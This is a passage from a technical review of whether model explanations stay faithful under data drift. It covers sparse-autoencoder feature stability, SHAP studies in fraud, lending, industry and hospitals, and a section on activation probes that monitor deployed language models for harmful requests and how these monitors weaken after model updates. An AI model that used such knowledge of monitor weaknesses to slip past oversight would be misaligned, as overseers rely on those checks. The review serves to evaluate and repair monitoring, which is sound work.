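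The study also covered three select-then-predict models, which pick part of a text and classify it from that part alone. HardKUMA's score on news topics fell from 85% to 77% on the latest texts, and SPECTRA's score on fact-checking fell from 50% to about 40%. FRESH trains a new BERT on the 20% of words with the highest attributions. When the attributions came from scaled attention, it scored close to the full-text BERT on most tasks in all periods.

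Results from FRESH also cast doubt on the sufficiency score. On news topics, the words DeepLIFT selected had lower sufficiency than random words, yet a classifier trained on them did about as well as one trained on the words scaled attention selected. Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency cannot be trusted. The original BERT was never trained on isolated words, so its response to them may be erratic. But FRESH does not show which words the original model used, because a new classifier can learn from clues that the original did not use.

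These results show that explanations can be faithful on old texts but not on new ones, though the results come from small models that each performed one task. Much of the recent work on larger models examines their internal activity instead.

### Dictionaries of internal features

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it in many unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

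$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction, and $z$ lists the strengths of the dictionary entries, nearly all of which are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, called a feature. In this section, "feature" therefore means a pattern inside the model, not an input such as debt. Training makes the reconstruction error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ small while keeping $z$ sparse. The common TopK version makes $z$ sparse by keeping only the $k$ largest strengths.

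Another language model can then read the texts that activate a feature and describe what they have in common, such as "percent symbols". The dictionary starts from random weights, so retraining it can produce a different dictionary for the same language model.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they had to match the features before comparing them:

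1. The Hungarian algorithm paired each feature with exactly one from the other dictionary, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible.
2. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions.
3. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The threshold for a match is also lenient, because directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart.

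Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in a larger experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on a middle layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other 95 dictionaries. This is compatible with the 42%, because the language model, the layer and the dictionary size all differ. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only the decoder directions and let several features share a match, although one-to-one matching hardly changed their result.

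They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The table shows how the type of dictionary affects how many features are stable or unstable. ReLU dictionaries use a penalty to keep $z$ sparse, while JumpReLU dictionaries learn a separate threshold for each feature.

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
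|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU dictionaries are the most stable, but they need almost three times as many active features as TopK to explain a similar amount of variance. JumpReLU matches the larger TopK dictionary's reconstruction with a third as many unstable features. Longer training improves stability only up to a point. In the main TopK setting, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

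### Making dictionaries more stable

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure whether independent runs produce equivalent features. Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, reached 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language models with suitable design choices. They also found that more consistent features had more similar descriptions. However, an average can hide many failures. If half of the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

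Archetypal dictionaries restrict which directions a feature can take. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build each feature as a weighted average of real activations:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $D$ are the features, and $C$ contains 32,000 typical activations found by clustering. Each row of $W$ has non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ allows a small deviation. On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched features rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, while the variance explained stayed at about 89%.

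Part of this gain may come from the method's design. In the published pseudocode, every feature starts at one of the typical activations, so runs that share $C$ start from the same dictionary. Features in the same dictionary also resemble each other more (the highest similarity between any two rose from 0.73 to 0.97), which makes a close match easier to find.

Better evidence for the method comes from a test with known answers. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether single features could identify each object. Archetypal dictionaries were about 94% accurate on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK. All their experiments used image models, so the benefit for language models remains to be shown.

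Gerasimov and colleagues instead combined features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. The operator has to train several dictionaries to get one, and the method discards rare features that may be real.

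### Artefacts or several valid decompositions?

The unstable features in these results may be artefacts of training the dictionary, or the same activity may have several valid decompositions and each run finds one of them.

A two-dimensional example shows how the second reading could be true. One dictionary describes points in a plane by their horizontal and vertical directions, and another uses the two diagonals. Both can reconstruct every point exactly, but their directions are 45 degrees apart. If the data lie mostly along the horizontal and vertical directions, the first dictionary needs fewer active features, so training should favour it. If the data spread evenly over the plane, neither dictionary has this advantage, and the random seed determines which one training finds. Retraining a lender's model on near-duplicate inputs, such as annual salary and monthly pay, creates a similar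 ambiguity.

Several findings support the artefact reading:

- Unstable features have little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely they are active, and the reconstruction still suffered much less.
- Descriptions of unstable features more often refer to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appears in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.
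- A convincing description proves little. Dictionaries for a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, could also get high scores for their descriptions.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives another reason to distrust feature descriptions. It analysed 40 candidate "reasoning" features in Gemma-2-2B and found no genuine ones. It classified 36 with high confidence as responding to something else, such as formal sentence structure. However, a feature can be real and recur in every run but still have the wrong description.

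Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for several valid decompositions in an artificial dataset whose true features they knew. Of 100 features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The dictionaries found the 80 in almost every run, but the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although they were just as real.

In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run also span much the same region of activation space as those from another. The region has an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, and two random regions of that size would overlap considerably too, so this finding is weaker than the one about the plane in the artificial data. Paulo and Belrose also found features that occurred in only one dictionary but had clear, accurate descriptions, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

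Both readings are probably right about some features. Stable features are unlikely to be artefacts, because the share of stable features collapsed in the random GPT-2. For unstable features, the evidence supports claims about the group more than about any single feature. Paulo and Belrose therefore call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of what the model uses. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in design and evaluation make it harder to judge how well the dictionaries work.

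An auditor who wants to rely on one feature should therefore check that it recurs in several dictionaries, then change its strength and see whether the model's output responds as the feature's description implies.

### Dictionaries after fine-tuning

A dictionary made for a base model often still reconstructs the activations of its fine-tuned version. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and their chat versions. Switching from web text to chat conversations on the same model increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3%, so the change in text increased the error more than the change in weights.

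Features can behave differently after fine-tuning even when reconstruction is good. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13 to 17% of tokens whose activations differed most between the base and chat models. On these tokens, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of the 100 active features that each dictionary allowed per token. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones. A feature description written for the base model may therefore mislead someone who uses it to interpret the chat model.

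*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured a similar contrast in Gemma 3 1B. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with those from before fine-tuning, but the similarity of the feature strengths fell to 0.557. In an early layer, the two figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

Chopra interprets the lower figures as evidence of changes that are not visible in the raw activations, but the dictionary may also exaggerate small changes. Suppose a feature counts as active only above a strength of 1.0. If fine-tuning lowers its strength from 1.02 to 0.98, its recorded strength drops from 1.02 to zero. A useful control would add random changes to the old activations, equal in size to those from fine-tuning, and measure how much the feature strengths shift. Only a larger shift after fine-tuning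 than in this control would show that the training had targeted particular features.

An operator also has to decide how to judge whether a dictionary still works. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) tracks models as they are repeatedly trained on their own output. In Gemma, reconstruction became much worse in the deeper layers, but tests of the features gave mixed results. At the middle layer, features became worse at identifying concepts in later generations, and fine-tuning the dictionary reversed much of that decline.

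### Probes after a model update

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations, for example whether a request is harmful. It usually computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it depends on one direction in activation space. Probes take little enough compute to monitor a deployed model, but developers often change the model and keep the old probe.

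Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how updates to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B affect probes. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, did so in 43% of cases, and LoRA on a quantized model did so in 54%. In about 14% of the fine-tuning cases, the AUC fell below 0.70.

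The damage depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The table combines all types of update. Recall is the share of positive cases that the probe detects when it wrongly flags 1% of negative cases.

| Probe | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −0.067 |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −0.100 |
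| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −0.117 |
| Refusal or compliance | 8% | −0.005 | −0.033 |

The AUC can make an outdated probe look better than it is. For high-stakes situations, the AUC hardly changed, but at a strict false-alarm limit the probe typically missed an additional 12% of the cases it should catch. The percentages in the table are also less certain than the 2,520 cases suggest, because many cases differ only in the layer or the probe's training sample. The 720 ordinary LoRA cases come from just six fine-tuned additions.

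The information was usually still there. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels:

1. Run the old and new models on the same unlabelled texts.
2. Fit a linear map that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible.
3. Apply the map to new activations before passing them to the old probe.

This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the loss or raise the AUC above 0.70, but the reported results were much better than that. For personal information, the best repaired probes had an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

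A second study found hardly any loss in probe performance after fine-tuning. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to each model's chat version and to a version trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

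Geometry explains part of this. If the safe and unsafe requests form two equal round clouds, a probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the distance between them. A rotation of 30 degrees keeps 87% of that distance, which lowers an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models kept more, 88 to 98%, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore.

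The two studies conflict less than it seems. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording. Duan used the same set for the refusal probe, which was also the most stable probe in that study. The choice of tokens may also matter. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the plain request, whereas Duan used the activations at the final token of a request in chat format, just before the model answers.

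*Represented but misread* (2026) suggests why the position where the answer forms could be less stable. In its experiments, probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and fine-tuned models with little loss at the tokens of the text, but only partly at the answer position, and hardly at all there for one model and set of texts.

Moving a probe to a different model is harder, because the two models' activations have no common coordinates. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) aligns them using unlabelled neutral text. The simplest probes, which use the direction from one class's average activation to the other's, transferred best. Closer alignment between the two models did not guarantee better transfer.

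### Probes on new kinds of text

A probe can also fail when the texts change but the model doesn't, because it may have learned a clue that predicts the label only in its training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes for true statements failed on simple negations. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), the performance of probes for language proficiency dropped by 37.9% on texts from other collections, probably because the probes had relied on the texts' language and topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes also performed poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

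*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies probes that predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. The probes performed worse on tasks they were not trained on, especially those with long answers, but new probes trained on those tasks worked well. The activations still contained the information, but their relation to correctness had changed, which is concept drift for the probe. Duan's label-free repair relies on a map between the old and new models' activations, so it cannot help when only the texts change. The operator needs labelled examples of the new texts.

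Some probes still work on new texts. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests probes that detect when a model mixes up which detail in its prompt belongs to which entity. When the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of distracting material changed, the probes still detected these mix-ups better than the model's own confidence did on all six models, by an average of 0.10.

Even a probe that still ranks texts reasonably well may need a new alarm threshold. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest. On OR-Bench, another public dataset, the same threshold caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic requests, because the probes gave them lower scores. With their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. On OR-Bench, a classifier given only the text did almost as well as the probe for one of the four models, so that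 probe may have been detecting little more than alarming words. An operator should therefore recheck the threshold on recent labelled texts and compare the probe with a text-only classifier on the same examples, even if the model has not changed.

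## What tests in fraud, credit, industry and hospitals found

Researchers have tracked explanations on changing data in fraud detection, lending, a power station and emergency departments. Most measured whether the explanations changed, but few checked whether the explanations still matched the model or how much they would vary without drift. Several reported signs of drift may therefore have simpler causes.

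### Explanations of rare fraud cases

Fraud analysts mostly review suspicious payments, a tiny share of the total. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) used synthetic card payments from 2019 and 2020 to test whether explanations of fraud cases change more from month to month than those of all payments. Wu trained one XGBoost model once, on the first three months, and retrained another every month on all the data so far. Wu did not measure fidelity.

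For each month, Wu averaged the absolute SHAP values of up to 2,000 payments and scaled the averages so that they added up to 1. If $p$ and $q$ are the resulting shares for two consecutive months and $m$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the months is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

If two features each have a 50% share and one share rises to 58%, the distance is 0.057. The number of alerts in the table is an estimate based on the size of the dataset.

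| Payments | Cases per month | Distance, fixed model | Distance, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 2,000 | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Alerts (highest-scoring 1%) | about 770 | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| Fraud | 258 to 592 | 0.057 | 0.074 |

The fixed model's explanations seem to move almost five times as much for fraud as for all traffic, but the groups differ in size, and smaller groups give noisier averages. The noise comes from which payments happen to be in each month's group, because Wu's version of SHAP takes its averages from the structure of the trees and makes no random draws.

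Wu recomputed the all-traffic distance with other sample sizes and got 0.017 with 1,000 payments, 0.012 with 2,000 and 0.009 with 5,000. If the months differed only by sampling error, the distance would shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, from 0.017 with 1,000 payments to about 0.008 with 5,000. The measured values are close to this, so most of the 0.012 is probably sampling error.

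By the same rule, a sample of 400 ordinary payments, roughly the number of frauds in an average month, would give a distance of about 0.027, nearly half the value for fraud. Wu points out that the fraud figure is more than three times the all-traffic figure at every sample size, but even the smallest of those samples was well over twice that monthly number of frauds.

Noise could account for the whole gap if the attributions of fraud cases vary about twice as much as those of ordinary payments. The distance measured for alerts, 0.043, is consistent with this. If the distance for fraud were pure noise, a group of 770 similar cases would have a distance of 0.041.

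Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, also found that explanations of attacks are less steady, using fixed models and data that were not split by time. Tolay trained the models to detect attacks in network traffic from a testbed of 105 smart devices. When Tolay changed the inputs slightly without changing the predicted class, the attributions for attacks moved 1.8 to 6 times as much as those for harmless traffic, depending on the model. This measures sensitivity to small changes, not differences between cases, so it supports the noise interpretation only indirectly.

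A direct test would pool the fraud cases from all months, draw pairs of random groups of 400 and compute the distance between the two groups in each pair. If these distances are also about 0.05, the monthly figures are not evidence of drift.

Retraining had a clearer effect. It tripled the all-traffic distance from 0.012 to 0.037 with the same sample size, so the model's use of its features changed. Wu did not train control models on data from a single period, so the new data and the randomness of training could both have contributed.

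Monitoring fraud separately is sensible whatever the cause of the gap, because 2,000 random payments contain only about ten frauds, too few to affect an overall chart. Confirmed fraud labels arrive late, so an operator can use alerts, which are available at once. A retrained model flags different payments, so the operator should explain the same set of alerts with both the old and the new model.

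### Old explanations of a new fraud detector

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) measured fidelity directly on real online payments from the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset. The detector was an Isolation Forest, which separates payments by random splits and treats those that need few splits as suspicious. Its explainer, ExIFFI, follows a payment down each tree. At every split, it gives the feature used a score: the number of training cases before the split divided by the number on the payment's side after it. A feature scores 100 for a split that isolates one case from 100, and 2 for a split that halves the group.

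Ozechi trained one detector on the earliest 60% of the data and kept it fixed. Ozechi then split the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 payments each and trained a separate detector on each window. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced its top five features with their medians from the original training period and measured the relative change in the anomaly score. In the overall test, the top feature had 24 times the effect of a random one, so ExIFFI finds features that matter to the detector.

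| Detector trained on | Effect in window 1 | Effect in window 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest 60%, then fixed | 0.0349 | 0.0317 | −9.1% |
| Window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0293 | −10.7% |
| Window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0304 | −9.2% |
| Window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0303 | −3.5% |
| Window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0289 | −5.6% |

Ozechi interprets the 9.1% fall as a loss of fidelity under drift, but much of it may come from differences in the later payments. Even the detector trained on window 4 scores lower there than on window 1, and the fixed detector scores higher on window 4 than the detector trained on it. If the later payments' values are closer to the medians, for example, replacing them with the medians has less effect. Dividing each result by the effect of random features in the same window would help to test this.

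The effects are also small in absolute terms. Replacing the top five of 376 features changed the anomaly score by about 3%, and those five carried about 18% of the total attribution. An analyst who is given five reasons for an alert therefore sees a small part of the explanation, even when the detector is new.

A second experiment tested whether the fixed detector's explanations still described newer detectors. Replacing the features in the old explanations had 72 to 77% of the effect of replacing those in the new ones. It also had at least 13 times the effect of replacing random features, so the old explanations were still informative.

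The loss of a quarter cannot be attributed to drift without a control, because an Isolation Forest chooses its splits at random and two detectors trained on the same payments can also rely on somewhat different features. The ratio was already 75% in the first window and showed no trend afterwards, as expected if retraining itself caused most of the loss. Ozechi could check this by retraining on the earliest 60% with a new random seed and applying the old explanations to that detector. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the paper describes the newer detectors as trained on a single window in one place and on all data up to that window in another.

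Ozechi found no concept drift, so the setting should isolate the effect of covariate shift. One of the two tests checked whether the fraud labels help a classifier tell old payments from new ones. This test is weak because only about 4% of payments are fraudulent, and even a large change in those payments would hardly affect the classifier's overall accuracy.

### Stable rankings in credit scoring

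In credit scoring, the main finding is that some explanations change very little. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained an XGBoost model on real Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016 and kept it fixed for 2017 and 2018. The rankings of its 18 features by average absolute SHAP value had a correlation of 0.9959 between the two years, which means that only two pairs of adjacent features swapped places. Tiwari did not measure fidelity.

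The inputs did shift. The population stability index for revolving credit use, measured against the training period, rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, and values above 0.25 usually count as a large change. Some of this shift may come from the choice of loans, because Tiwari kept only those that borrowers had repaid in full or the lender had written off. Many loans from 2018 were presumably still running, so those left in the data may be an unusual group that finished early.

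The stable ranking also coincided with a drop in precision, the share of predicted defaults that were real, from 35% to 26%. The model flagged similar shares of borrowers in 2017 and 2018 (67% and 65% of those who defaulted, 37% and 34% of those who repaid). Precision fell mainly because the default rate dropped from 23% to 16%. SHAP values do not use the outcomes, so they could not have revealed this change.

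In the study by Zafar and colleagues, feature rankings also stayed stable while performance fell. They used fixed models and did not test fidelity either. They added noise to the inputs and called this covariate shift, but because they left the outcomes unchanged, the noise also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, adding random errors to the debts in a lender's records makes recorded debt weaker evidence of default. A fixed model still uses recorded debt in the same way, so its feature ranking can stay the same while its predictions get worse. Only one of their comparisons, between spending-survey data from 2017–2019 and from 2020, contains natural drift.

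### Adaptive versions of SHAP

Some methods change the explanation to keep it steady as borrowers change. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, compared three of them on loans from 2015 to 2024. The dataset was built to mirror real economic changes and includes a simulated recession. John retrained an XGBoost model every year on all earlier data and tested these variants:

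- **Reweighting** adjusts each feature's SHAP value according to how far the feature's distribution has shifted.
- **A sliding background** replaces the reference sample with recent cases, for example from the last six months.
- **A surrogate** is a small linear model that learns to imitate the SHAP values and corrects them when they depart from past patterns.

Reweighting made explanations more stable in some years and less stable in others. The sliding background gave the most consistent improvement, and the surrogate came close. But there was little room to improve, because ordinary SHAP explanations already had a cosine similarity of 0.991 to 0.998 from year to year. Their rank correlation (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. John's averages for the adaptive methods, about 0.995 for cosine similarity and 0.89 for rank correlation, lie within those ranges.

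John did not test the fidelity of any variant, and each can become steadier without describing the model better. Reweighting breaks local accuracy, because the attributions no longer add up to the model's score. Suppose the refused applicant's score of 1.6 is the sum of 1.2 for debt and 0.4 for missed payments. If the method halves the debt attribution because debts have shifted, the sum falls to 1.0, although the model still gives debt its full weight.

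A sliding background keeps local accuracy but moves the comparison group along with the population. Suppose debts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the model gives them a weight of 0.6, and average debt rises by one unit. The average size of the debt attribution rises from 0.48 to 0.70 with the old reference sample but stays at 0.48 with a recent one. Both sets of SHAP values are correct for the same model, but those from the recent sample look steadier because they leave out the shift in the population.

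The surrogate carries the greatest risk. If retraining gives missed payments more weight, the new attributions will differ from past patterns, and the surrogate may pull them back towards the old ones, so the applicant would get an explanation of the model as it was before retraining.

An operator can test all three by computing infidelity on the current model for both the adapted and the ordinary attributions. John changed borrowers' credit scores by 10% and found that the predicted risk moved in the expected direction. This checks whether the model behaves sensibly, but not whether the explanations predict how far the risk moves.

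John also reports that the difference in positive predictions between racial groups fell by 0.026, with no loss of accuracy. The drop came from setting separate decision thresholds for different groups, which changes who gets a loan, so it is not evidence that steadier explanations make lending fairer.

### A power station after a model failure

In *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) studied retraining using data from a 660-megawatt power station in Pakistan. A neural network predicted the drop in gas pressure across a heat exchanger from six temperatures and two oxygen readings. It was trained on January data and failed in April, when its daily error was more than double the original test error three times in a row. The researchers then updated it by retraining only the last layer, retraining all layers, or using an ensemble of networks.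 They did not measure fidelity.

SHAP ranked one air temperature as the most important feature before the failure and after nearly all of the updates. A second air temperature briefly ranked first when there were few new data, but the original one returned to first as more arrived. Ashraf and colleagues attribute the swap to the lack of data and take the otherwise constant order as a sign that the feature importance is accurate.

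But constancy is weak evidence of accuracy here, because all the updates build on the old network, which favours the old ranking. The swap may also have a cause other than a change in the plant. The same hot gas heats both streams of air, so their temperatures probably carry similar information, like annual salary and monthly pay, and which one ranks first may depend on the data sampled. To check, the operator could repeat the update on several random subsets of the same small size. If the top-ranked input varies from subset to subset, the swap does not show a change in the plant.

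Operators would also see different explanations depending on which update they choose. The paper recommends the ensemble for batches of five days, but it reports a larger error for the ensemble (0.056) than for retraining the last layer (0.040).

### The cost of checking

Most of these controls require computing many more explanations. Tolay measured how long exact SHAP values take to compute for three types of tree-based model on the same computer. The last column gives the average Jaccard index between the top five features before and after a slight change to the input.

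| Model | Time to predict 5,000 cases | Time to explain them | Top-five Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.0004 s | 5.6 s | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.025 s | 701 s | 0.89 |
| XGBoost | 0.004 s | 1.5 s | 0.78 |

The random forest had 150 trees with up to 20 levels, and XGBoost had 300 trees with up to 8, so tree depth probably explains much of the difference in explanation time. If explanation time grows in proportion to the number of cases, explaining 2,000 cases with each of ten control models would take about 47 minutes for the random forest and 6 seconds for XGBoost. A team that expects to audit its explanations often should consider explanation time when choosing a model.

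The explanations that took the least computation also had the least stable top features. For XGBoost, the typical cosine similarity after a small change was 0.997, but the typical Jaccard index was 0.67, which means one of the top five features had been replaced.

Tolay's checks provide little evidence that the explanations are faithful. One confirmed that the attributions add up to the model's output, but they can do so even when they divide it wrongly among the features. In another, Tolay removed the feature that XGBoost's built-in measure ranked as by far the most important and retrained the model. The F1 score, which combines precision and the share of attacks found, changed by less than 0.0001. This shows that other features can replace the missing one after retraining, but the original model may still have used it.

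Explaining fewer cases also saves time. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases, explaining only the predicted attacks cut the work by about half but left every missed attack unexplained. Tolay therefore also explained cases whose predicted risk exceeded a low threshold. For XGBoost, this covered 95% of the missed attacks and saved 23% of the work. When attacks made up 95% of the traffic, the saving fell to 2.6%.

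Such a rule is useful for reviewing decisions, but tracking explanations over time still needs a fixed set of cases or a random sample of all cases.

### Emergency departments during COVID-19

The pandemic caused a large natural shift in the data. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained an XGBoost model on real records from Southampton to predict which patients an English emergency department would admit. They kept the model fixed, and its AUC fell from 0.856 before the first lockdown to 0.826 in the five weeks after it began.

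Duckworth and colleagues tracked the weekly average of each feature's absolute SHAP value as a share of the patient's total. Respiration rate became more important in December 2019, during the flu season, and again in March 2020. In the first weeks of March, the explanations had shifted but the model's performance had not yet fallen measurably. They suggest that SHAP values could be used to detect problems early.

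Simpler figures gave the same warning, though, by showing that fewer patients were walking in and that staff were recording vital signs more often. SHAP adds to this by showing which of these changes affect the model's predictions. One winter of data is also too little to show that the importance of respiration rate can reveal an outbreak.

Some shifts came from record-keeping. The hospital's system had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult", and the recorded complaint became less important to the model. When the hospital later added the category, a model trained before the pandemic would have had to treat the new category as missing information. A similar change in importance could occur even if the patients stayed the same.

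A feature's share of the total attribution can also change when its own attribution does not. Suppose a patient's attributions are 0.2 for respiration rate and 0.6 for age, so respiration rate has a quarter of the total. If the attribution for age falls to 0.2, the share for respiration rate doubles to a half. Analysts should therefore plot the unscaled values as well. The weekly averages also became noisier, because attendances fell from about 1,500 a week to about 850.

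Duckworth and colleagues propose that if performance falls while the SHAP values stay the same, the relation between inputs and outcome has probably changed, which is known as concept drift. This rule is reasonable as a first guess, but an average can hide changes within groups of patients. The rule does not apply when performance and SHAP values change at once, as they did in the pandemic. The researchers acknowledge that they could not formally detect concept drift, and they did not test fidelity.

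*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, shows that a stable performance measure can also mislead. The researchers used 589,310 real emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia. They trained an XGBoost model on data from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on the next six years with and without regular retraining.

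| | Training period | Fixed model, 2018–2023 | Retrained every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| Average error in daily bed forecast | 0.04 beds | 7.4 beds | 4.0 beds |
| Average gap between predicted and actual admission rates | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 |

The fixed model ranked patients slightly better in later years than in its training period, but its probabilities had become less accurate. SHAP values can't reveal this kind of error, because they can faithfully explain a probability that is wrong.

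Williams and colleagues did not measure fidelity or track how explanations changed. Their SHAP chart pools six years of results from a model they retrained every quarter, so a feature that mattered greatly in 2018 and hardly at all in 2023 would appear moderately important throughout. Separate charts for each model on the same patients would show such a change.

Such charts also need a measure of noise. *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning* (2026) measures it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the training data, computing the SHAP summary for each, and reporting how much each feature's rank varies. If a feature's rank typically varies by two places between samples, a one-place move from one year to the next is within the noise.

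### Signs of failure and checks

Feature importance can shift before drift begins, for reasons unrelated to the drift. *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI* (2026) tracks SHAP importance on KDD Cup 1999, an old network-traffic dataset, with a separate model for each of ten time windows. The researchers added drift artificially at window 5, and accuracy fell there, but the importance values had already shifted at window 3. The paper presents this as two windows of advance notice, although drift added at window 5 cannot have caused the earlier shift. That shift must have come from noise or some other change in the data, and an operator who retrained in response would have acted on a false alarm.

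The table lists the failures and doubtful signs from these studies, with a check for each. Each check tests whether the likely cause or a real change in the model or the population is responsible, except where the main alternative explanation is noise.

| Sign | Example | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of rare cases move more than those of all cases | Wu | Fewer cases in each month | Compare random groups of the same size, drawn from all months together |
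| Fidelity falls as a fixed model ages | Ozechi | Later cases respond less to any replacement | Test a newly trained model on the same cases, with random features as a control |
| Old explanations fit a new model less well | Ozechi | Randomness in training | Retrain on the old data with a new seed and repeat the test |
| Rankings stay the same while predictions get worse | Zafar and colleagues | The relation to the outcome has changed, which SHAP values do not register | Measure errors and the accuracy of probabilities once outcomes are known |
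| An adapted explanation is steadier | John | The method follows the population or smooths away changes in the model | Compare its infidelity on the current model with that of ordinary SHAP values |
| The leading feature changes briefly after an update | Ashraf and colleagues | Few new data, or two inputs that carry similar information | Repeat the update on random subsets of the same size |
| A small input change replaces a top feature | Tolay | Nearly equal attributions | Measure how far the model's output moves and whether the gap between the two features exceeds the noise floor |
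| Importance jumps within a few weeks | Duckworth and colleagues | New recording habits or categories | Count missing values and new categories, and resample each week's cases |
| Explanations shift before the drift begins | *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework* | Ordinary variation between windows | Count how often similar shifts occur in periods without drift |
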